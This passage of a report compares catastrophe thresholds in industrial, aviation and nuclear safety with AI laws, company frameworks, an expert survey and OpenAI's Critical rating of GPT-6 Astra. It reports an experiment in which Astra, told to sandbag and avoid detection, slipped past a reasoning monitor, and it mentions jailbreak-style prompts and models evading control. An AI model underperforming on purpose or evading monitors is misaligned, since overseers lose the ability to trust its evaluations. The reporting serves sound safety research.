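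For chemical plant accidents, the case for judging risk by expected deaths seems stronger, since a country can recover from an accident that kills 50 people or 500. That case weakens as the toll approaches a whole population, because nobody would be left to rebuild and there would be no later generations. The argument for giving large accidents extra weight is strongest at these extreme tolls, where there is the least evidence to support the F-N line.

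Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander objected in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997) that judging a plant by whether its curve crosses a line can lead to unreasonable decisions. Suppose a plant has one possible accident, which would kill 50 people and is expected once in 4,000 years. The plant breaks HSE's limit, although its expected deaths are only 0.0125 a year. Another plant could have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths and still pass if its curve stayed just under the slope −1 line. Its expected deaths would be about 0.075 a year, six times as many.

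That total also depends on where the line stops. Every tenfold range of accident sizes adds about 0.023 expected deaths a year. HSE's boundary of 75,000 expected deaths matches a line that ends at 1,000 deaths, if the figure is per million years. Extending the line to 8 billion deaths would roughly triple the total to 0.23 expected deaths a year, and a line with no end would allow an infinite number. So even a criterion based on expected deaths requires specifying the largest possible accident.

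### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators limit each kind of failure separately. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets lower frequency limits for more harmful failures. The limit for a major failure, which might injure passengers, is about one per 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a hazardous failure, which might kill a small number of people other than the flight crew, is about one per 10 million flight hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure, which kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, is about one per billion flight hours.

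The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the limit of one in a billion flight hours from an overall objective of fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 different failures that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one occurrence in a billion hours. A fleet of 2,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulates 150 million hours. At the limit, each of these failures has about a one-in-seven chance of happening during the fleet's service.

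Besides meeting the number, a design must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. The FAA instructs designers to assume that any one component will fail on any flight, and to consider what else may fail after it. It also counts several failures as one unless someone can show they are independent. The depot's boiler would fail that rule if its relief valve and bursting disc shared an inlet pipe, however low its calculated burst rate.

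The single-failure rule has a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable and experienced person would agree could not realistically happen. The FAA does not let applicants use probability to make this case, so the rule still protects passengers when an engineer wrongly assumes that failures are independent and calculates a probability that is too low.

The agency also does not require a numerical probability where none can be credibly estimated. Evacuations happen in so many circumstances that nobody can assign them a probability, so the FAA exempts certain cabin safety equipment from the probability rule and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. It also considers it infeasible to quantify errors by pilots or mechanics. For complex systems, including those that depend on software, testing every possible state may be impossible. Manufacturers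 can then use development assurance, a process of setting requirements, checking that they are complete, and verifying that the design meets them. The process must be more rigorous when the possible failure is more severe.

### Factories, cars and reactors

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry, such as a circuit that shuts off a burner when pressure rises too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and the required level depends on how much risk the system has to remove.

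| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Suppose the depot's boiler pressure rises dangerously once in 50 years, and the army wants a burst no more than once in 100,000 years. If an electronic cut-out is the only protection, it must fail no more than once in 2,000 surges, which requires SIL 3. Under the standard, an engineer cannot claim better than the SIL 4 range for a single system. More protection requires adding a separate kind of safeguard or making the process less dangerous.

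For software, whose failures are systematic rather than random, a SIL determines which development methods engineers should use. The software part of IEC 61508 lists AI as a way of correcting faults and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above.

Cars need a different scheme because the driver can often prevent an accident. ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, rates each dangerous malfunction by severity, by exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters) and by controllability (how easily the driver or other people can avoid harm). These ratings together give an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, or no special requirement. Sudden brake failure at speed gets the worst rating on all three scales, so it is level D. An equally severe and uncontrollable malfunction is level A if it can occur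 only in a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year.

Under ISO 26262, assessors estimating exposure must not consider how many vehicles carry the system, so a design fault gets the same level in 500 sports cars as in 5 million hatchbacks. This is reasonable when crashes happen one at a time and a recall can follow the first few, but it would not account for a fault that disabled every car at once. The severity scale has no separate category for that event either, because its highest category covers life-threatening and fatal injuries regardless of the number of victims.

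The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets its safety goals relative to the risks people already face. Its policy statement *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants* (1986) says that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. A similar goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer to 0.1% of the risk from other causes. With an accidental death rate of about 5 in 10,000 a year, the first goal comes to 5 in 10 million a year. Because these risks are hard to calculate, the commission's staff also use engineering benchmarks, including core damage no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, which averages to once a century in a country with 100 reactors.

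These are goals for the industry as a whole, and individual plants do not have to prove that they meet them. The goals concern the risk to the average person near a plant, so they do not become stricter when more people live there. They also leave out evacuation and contaminated land. The 2011 accident at Fukushima displaced more than 100,000 people but caused no prompt deaths from radiation, so almost none of the damage would have counted against the goal for prompt deaths.

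### Why testing cannot demonstrate such rates

A test without failures gives less assurance than people tend to expect. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of λ that makes this chance 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound after n failure-free hours is about 3/n.

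Showing a failure rate below one in a billion hours would require 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would need 340 years, and any repair that changed the design would mean starting the test again.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if testing is the only evidence, a program that has run for n hours without failing has roughly an even chance of running for another n. A manufacturer that claims a billion hours after testing for 10,000 must therefore base nearly all of its confidence on other evidence. Evidence about the design and development process helps, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could justify a claim so far beyond what was tested.

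Hardware engineers can save time by testing parts separately. Showing that a channel fails only once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which a hundred units can complete in about four months. If either of two such channels can fly the aircraft and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if 1 in 1,000 failures affects both channels, both fail once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the allowed rate of once in a billion hours.

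Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) why this shortcut fails for software. Separate teams writing versions of the same program tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. The manufacturer would have to prove to the same extreme standard that the versions fail independently, and doing so by testing takes as long as testing the whole system.

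The same arithmetic applies to an AI model. If a developer sends it a million test requests and gets no dangerous answers, the upper bound is 3 dangerous answers per million requests, so a service that handles a billion requests a day could still produce 3,000 of them daily. This bound also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. An attacker deliberately searches for requests the developer did not try, and 3/n does not limit how often that search will succeed.

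### What the criteria rely on

All of these criteria assume a defined system. The FAA certifies one aircraft design, operated and maintained under approved procedures, and HSE can draw a boundary around a chemical site. A model's trained parameters are just as well defined, but customers change how it is used after release by giving it new instructions, tools and data. Khlaaf's operational design domains would partly define how a model is used, but each would cover only one use.

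The criteria also depend on a physical limit to the damage, such as the number of seats on an aircraft. HSE required operators of major chemical sites to estimate the greatest number of people an accident could kill. They could estimate this from the amount of chemical on site, how far it would spread and who lived nearby. A general-purpose model has no such built-in limit, because the harm depends on the systems it can reach and on what people do with its answers.

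Engineers also need to know how the system can fail, even if they do not understand every detail of how it works. The FAA gives the example of equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind. Its software may be complicated, but it can fail only by giving false alerts, misleading information or no prediction. Nobody has such a short list of possible failures for a model that writes code, answers laboratory questions and operates other software, or good grounds for believing that a longer list is complete.

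The numerical criteria matter less than the design rules behind them, such as separating backup systems and preventing faults from spreading. Developers can apply some of these rules to the systems around a model, using access controls, separate filters and limits on what the model can operate, but the model itself has no accepted equivalent. Engineers cannot divide its parameters into compartments and show that a fault in one will stay there, and a second copy cannot serve as a backup because it has all the faults of the original.

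Flight hours would also be a misleading unit for AI. A million copies of a model running at once would complete a billion hours of operation in six weeks. A failure that occurs once per billion hours, which an airline might never see, would then happen about every six weeks, and each one could affect far more people than an aircraft can carry.

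## What counts as a catastrophe in AI laws and surveys

AI laws in California and New York set their thresholds at almost the same toll as HSE's criterion for major industrial sites, which is 50 deaths. However, the laws attach no frequency to that toll and do not define what counts as one accident. AI companies and survey researchers mostly use much higher figures for severe or catastrophic harm, or give no figure.

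### The legal line in California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a "single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

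- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions leave out some very large harms. Help with a biological weapon counts even if a person directs every step, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful supervision. A ransomware campaign in which criminals use AI to write the emails and malware would probably fall outside the definition, even if it caused $5 billion in damage.

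The severity line determines which dangers a large developer must address in its published safety framework. It also helps determine which events a developer must report to the state, normally within 15 days. Whether the law covers a company depends instead on computing power and, for the heavier duties, also on whether annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

New York's definition is almost identical to California's, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms. Under the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a loss in the value of equity is not property damage, so a $50 billion fall in a company's market value after an AI failure would not in itself be a catastrophe. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027, according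 to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

Both states had earlier considered a casualty threshold of 100, twice the final figure, with the same $1 billion threshold for damage. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) describes the July 2025 draft of SB 53 as covering risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that New York's original bill used 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes a later compromise with the governor that replaced much of the New York bill's text with California's.

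### Higher lines in company frameworks and a survey

Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, set a much higher threshold. Its example of a catastrophe, quoted in Kasirzadeh's *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), was "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", and an AI model had to cause the harm directly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

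Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, a model reaches the threshold for cyber attacks if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). That wording contains no number, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether $1 billion of harm would be enough. Because the threshold concerns expected harm, a model could presumably reach it by enabling many small attacks or one large one.

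*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the highest death threshold. The survey, led by researchers at MIT, asked 272 experts about harms on a five-level scale, where "catastrophic" starts at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

| Scheme | People harmed | Money | Unit of counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MIL-STD-882E*, Catastrophic | One death or permanent total disability | $10 million | One mishap |
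| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands dead | Hundreds of billions | "Large-scale devastation" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | No stated unit |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No figure | No figure | Additional expected harm |
| MIT-led survey | More than 1 million dead | $100 billion | One type of risk over five years |

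The survey's threshold for a catastrophe is about 20,000 times higher than the two states' in deaths, but only 100 times higher in money. If a model gave expert help with a nerve gas release that killed 60 people, the release would be a catastrophe under California law but would count as "substantial" in the survey, the middle of five levels. Readers of an expert estimate, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe, need to know which definition the experts used.

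None of the top categories has an upper limit. The survey's top category covers both a million deaths and human extinction, which would be about 8,000 times as many. Kasirzadeh makes a related complaint that Anthropic's 2023 safety levels have no defined maximum, whereas the laboratory biosafety levels that inspired them stop at 4.

The schemes also imply very different exchange rates between lives and money. Dividing each money threshold by the matching casualty threshold gives $20 million per casualty in the two state laws and $100,000 per death in the survey. Anthropic's 2023 wording gives about $100 million per death, if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. These ratios affect how harms are ranked, though nobody seems to have intended them as valuations of life. In the survey, a cyber attack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody ranks at the same level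 as a pandemic that kills a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different harms they describe at the same level may not be equivalent.

The state laws do not add the two kinds of harm together either. An incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage falls below both thresholds, while one with 51 serious injuries and no damage exceeds the casualty threshold.

### How 272 experts divided 100 points

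The MIT-led study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. They considered 24 types of risk, ranging from toxic content to weapons. Earlier work had distilled these types from 1,725 risks in 74 existing frameworks.

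Each expert rated only the types they knew about, so the number of ratings ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each type, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, publishes the wording and the full scale, which includes these two columns.

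| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

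Eight further columns cover harms such as damage to infrastructure, democracy and privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the expert was to rate it at the highest level any of them reached. A total surveillance state in which nobody dies can therefore count as "catastrophic".

The survey's five severity levels don't cover a loss of $50 billion. The researchers originally set the threshold for a catastrophic loss at $10 billion, but participants in a pilot test objected that this was too low because some existing harms exceed it every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion and left the gap because a sixth level would have made the survey harder to complete.

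The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices without adding AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five types of risk with the highest average severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Type of risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
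|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or a model's own conflicting goals. "Competitive dynamics" are races that lead developers to release unsafe systems. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 types had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Mitigations lowered the average severity of every type by 0.36 to 0.53 points, but five types still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 types still had at least a 5% chance.

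The fall between the scenarios is hard to interpret. The researchers described the mitigations in one sentence to avoid anchoring the answers, so each expert may have imagined different policies. The largest falls were among risks that started high, which had more room to fall.

### What the percentages can support

Averaging severity treats the five levels as equally spaced, which repeats the error of doing arithmetic with ordinal categories. An expert who puts all 100 points on "substantial" gets an average of 3, as does one who puts 50 on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic". Yet the first expects a loss of at most $100 million, while the second expects at least $50 billion. The table has a milder case, in which three risks tie at 3.49 although their chances of catastrophe differ by up to five percentage points, so the full distributions are more informative than the ranking.

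Averaging across experts also hides disagreement. If 10 experts in 100 put half their points on "catastrophic" and the other 90 put none there, the average is 5%. This may help explain why the average chance of catastrophe was 5% even for toxic content with mitigations in place. One expert wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years, but still gave it a small chance. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed most over how many points to give the top level.

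The percentages also don't determine the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, that chance would be 85%. If the same few events caused all the surveyed risks, it could be little more than 21.5%, the highest percentage for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint estimate, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Some of the risk types overlap, since help with a bioweapon could count as both a weapons risk and a dangerous capability.

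No one knows how well the experts estimate these probabilities. They are specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a track record, some of them nominated themselves, and people worried about a risk may be more likely to study it. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for catastrophes with a far higher minimum severity, such as 800 million deaths. The definitions differ so much that comparing the two sets of figures is a weak check on either.

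Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. HSE's limit appears to support them. Ten per cent over five years is about 2% a year, which is 100 times HSE's annual limit of 1 in 5,000 for an accident with 50 deaths. Their argument could therefore hold even if the 10% is a large overestimate, but only for the part of it that concerns deaths, which the survey did not ask about separately.

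The study is better evidence of what experts worry about, and why, than of how often disasters will happen. Even how they rank those worries depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most.

### One incident or a thousand

Neither state's definitions explain "single incident". Suppose 1,000 firms let copies of the same frontier model manage payments without supervision. One afternoon, a shared flaw leads every copy to take money from customers in a way that would be theft if a person did it. Each firm's customers lose $2 million, for a total of $2 billion.

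| Scheme | Counted as one incident | Counted as 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| *MIL-STD-882E* | Catastrophic | Critical |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Catastrophic | Below the line |
| MIT-led survey's scale | Severe | Substantial |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Below the line | Below the line |

There is a good case for counting the losses as one incident, because they have the same cause and happen on the same afternoon, and one repair by the developer would have prevented them all. There is also a case for counting a thousand, because each firm chose its own permissions and controls, and each theft has its own victims. Aviation offers some support for counting separately. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed five months apart, in 2018 and 2019, after the same flight-control software malfunctioned, and investigators treated the crashes as two accidents.

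For laws aimed at developers, counting by cause seems more sensible, because the developer controls the shared flaw and may be the only one who can see it. But a workable definition probably also needs a time limit. Without one, a flaw that let thieves take $1 million a day would become a $1 billion incident in less than three years, even though no government or insurer would call any single day's losses a disaster.

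How incidents are counted affects reporting most when the harm is financial. Both laws separately require developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. Neither has an equivalent rule for financial losses. If the thefts count as 1,000 incidents, the developer might not have to report a $2 billion loss. It could also leave simultaneous failures out of its safety framework by arguing that no single deployment could do enough damage.

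Measuring expected harm per year instead of harm per incident can reverse which risks count as catastrophic. Suppose one model enables fraud worth $3 million a day, while another has a 1 in 20 chance each year of enabling an attack that costs $10 billion. The fraud adds up to about $1.1 billion a year, and the attack averages $500 million a year. A threshold of $1 billion per incident covers only the attack, while a threshold of $1 billion in expected harm per year covers only the fraud, so a regulator worried about both needs two thresholds.

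Anterola and colleagues face this problem when they use expected annual harm to compare company thresholds. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and caution that this is not comparable with SB 53's figure for one incident. The MIT-led survey is similarly ambiguous because its question about harm from a type of risk over five years didn't specify whether to add events together. At $500 billion a year, cybercrime would cost $2.5 trillion over five years, so AI could reach the survey's $100 billion line by causing 4% of that harm, without any large attack. Two experts who agreed on the facts could therefore divide their points differently if one considered the total and the other considered the worst single attack.

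### Whether the numbers need a justification

Kasirzadeh objects that companies have not clearly and rigorously justified their thresholds. The threshold for a catastrophe could as easily be 10,000 deaths as 100,000, and whoever picks the number exercises authority over how society values lives. A company might also argue for a higher number to place its own model in a lower class. Kasirzadeh proposes international working groups that include ethicists, economists and AI researchers to set the thresholds, explain them publicly and decide how often to review them.

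The objection also applies to the state laws, since a threshold that moves from 100 casualties to 50 during drafting looks more bargained than calculated. But a legal threshold needs to be clear more than optimal. Nobody can prove that a speed limit should be 50 kilometres an hour rather than 48, but drivers are safer when everyone knows the limit. Companies likewise need to know their duties in advance, and a shared definition lets them avoid preparing different assessments for California and New York.

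How well this reply works depends on what the threshold triggers. The two laws mainly require companies to publish, assess and report, and New York caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If 50 casualties is too low, the main result is some unnecessary paperwork. A threshold that triggered a ban on a model would need a much stronger justification, and so does one that a company sets for itself, because the company gains if it is lax.

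An arbitrary threshold can also be hard to change. California's Department of Technology must review several of SB 53's definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "catastrophic risk". New York's new oversight office may recommend changes to any part of that state's law in its annual reports from 2028. Researchers are also adopting the thresholds. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that he and his co-authors defined a major AI-enabled terrorist attack by the same 50 casualties or $1 billion because frontier AI laws use those figures. This makes studies easier to compare with the law, but it isn't evidence that the thresholds are well chosen.

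Appealing to clarity is a weaker answer to Kasirzadeh's point about combined effects. Several models could each stay below a threshold but exceed it together, or a model could contribute to a disaster without directly causing it. The state laws cover the second case by requiring only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm. They handle the first less well because the harm must still come from a single incident, which is the least clear term in the definition. Legislators could clarify that term without reopening the argument about 50 or 100 casualties, for example by counting all harm from one flaw within 30 days as one incident.

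## Capability thresholds as risk tiers for AI

The laws in California and New York define a catastrophe by its casualties and cost, which a developer cannot measure before it releases a model. It can measure how well the model finds software flaws or answers questions about laboratory work, so AI companies classify their models mainly by ability. They choose a capability threshold for each kind of danger, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards.

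*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with two alternatives. A company could classify models by the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure and even to forecast but is a very poor guide to danger. It could also classify them by estimated risk, which is what people care about, but these estimates are still highly unreliable. Capability is a better guide to danger than computing power and is easier to test than risk.

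Classifying models by capability is convenient, but it leaves out how they are released. Suppose two models score equally well on a test of hacking. One company offers its model to 200 vetted security firms, and another lets anyone download its model and run it unsupervised. Both models are in the same class, although the second will reach far more criminals and nobody can withdraw it. The class also leaves out how often attackers try, how well their targets defend themselves and how much damage a successful attack does.

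### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of ability.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal |
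| Self-improvement | Is worth a strong mid-career engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, or speeds it up fivefold for several months |

The High level is for abilities that significantly increase an existing danger, and the Critical level is for those that could create a new kind of danger. In biology and cybersecurity, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. A Critical model needs them during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

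The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the final decision without needing outside approval, and a board committee oversees it.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance. "Sufficiently minimize" could mean a 1% or a 20% chance that the safeguards fail. HSE's tolerable region also depends on judgement, but it has upper and lower numerical limits and a regulator that does not profit from the activity.

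The 2025 edition also dropped two lower levels, Low and Medium, which OpenAI thought had no practical effect on its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the four levels had helped readers judge how dangerous a model was. Without them, a model just short of High looks the same as a harmless one. The top of the scale has a similar problem, because all models beyond the Critical threshold are in one class, however far beyond it they are.

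OpenAI sets no thresholds for some serious dangers, partly because it does not know how to test for them. To get thresholds, a danger must be plausible, severe, measurable, new since about 2021, and either immediate or irreversible in its effects. Nuclear weapons are excluded partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study what a model would add. A model's ability to survive and spread without human help has no thresholds either. It is on a separate research list because OpenAI considers its account of how the harm would happen too immature.

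### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The cyber threshold in its September 2025 framework refers to expected harm, but in practice the company's testers measure ability. They use early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold. Once a model reaches it, the company must write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release.

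Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. The policy distinguishes two levels of capability in biology and chemistry. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage. A CB-1 model needs protection against misuse and theft. The policy also relies on published Risk Reports that explain the dangers Anthropic's models pose and how the company is handling them. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the new version had weakened Anthropic's earlier promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

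In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model can thus be quite dangerous without reaching a threshold, so the assessment is worth reading as well as the class.

### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out its Critical level for cyber capability for Astra, a model it was still developing. It tightened network access, encrypted the model's parameters more strongly and monitored every use in which Astra could act through tools. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements, while other work on the model continued.

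OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold and that some training had stopped for two weeks. It also reported that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026).

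The main evidence came from experiments in which OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack widely used, well-protected software and were not allowed to guide it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra broke into a browser in 29 hours, but that copy turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of an operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

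The security firm Irregular had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's threshold requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and a browser and an operating system are only two. OpenAI could have used Irregular's findings to argue for the lower class, so it deserves credit for choosing the higher one.

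It is less clear that OpenAI followed its rule on halting development. In 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was still under way, and two weeks later OpenAI designated Astra under the existing framework. *Path to Astra* describes the new safeguards and judges them sufficient for release, but does not mention the instruction to halt development. Read strictly, that instruction required OpenAI to stop all work on Astra until it had set out a Critical standard, but a looser reading would count the controls it introduced in August as that standard. The wording allows either reading, and because OpenAI writes the standard, it also decides when the halt is over.

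The Critical level did not prevent a broad release either. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that Astra would go first to selected organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT users and software developers. OpenAI restricted the use of Astra's strongest cyber abilities instead. In its tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access programme for vetted defenders.

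The Critical rating described Astra's inherent risk, before safeguards, while OpenAI based the release on the residual risk that remained after them. That is a reasonable way to use a tier, but it makes public safety depend on the safeguards rather than the classification. On a set of prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and monitors have to catch the rest. They also catch some innocent work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

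### When the lower class cannot be shown

Before August, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High, the cyber level below Critical, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). This was the same cautious approach of assuming the higher class unless the evidence supports the lower one.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model belongs in the higher class. If it does, releasing it without extra safeguards would cause $1 billion of expected harm. The safeguards would cost $30 million and prevent an average of $100 million in harm, so they are worth buying even though the model probably does not need them. They would be worth buying at any probability above 3%, or above 0.3% if the expected harm were ten times greater.

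OpenAI applied the rule to Astra's biological abilities too. It ran four tests of whether the model could help a novice, and compared the scores with levels based on expert performance. Astra exceeded the expert-based level on three tests. On one of these, it answered only 63% of questions correctly, below the experts' 80%, but it had refused to answer many others. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers because somebody might get around them, which raised the score to 90%. It therefore treated Astra as High, while noting that laboratory studies with real people might change that conclusion.

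Taken literally, though, the rule would put every model in the top class, because a test shows only what testers managed to get out of a model. OpenAI itself regards such results as a lower bound on ability. Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough to rule a class out, and the documents give no figure. OpenAI decided that Astra was not Critical in biology because it fell short on all four tests for that level. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on one of them, which involved predicting how well altered virus shells would package. OpenAI said the thresholds for the other three tests were difficult to set, and it relied partly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 experts. These results make the lower class plausible but do not strictly rule out the higher one.

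Low scores may also become weaker evidence of low capability as models improve. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning flagged less than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These results don't show that Astra sandbagged on its own initiative, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did. This makes it harder to justify a lower risk class from test scores alone.

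### What counts as an estimate under the EU code

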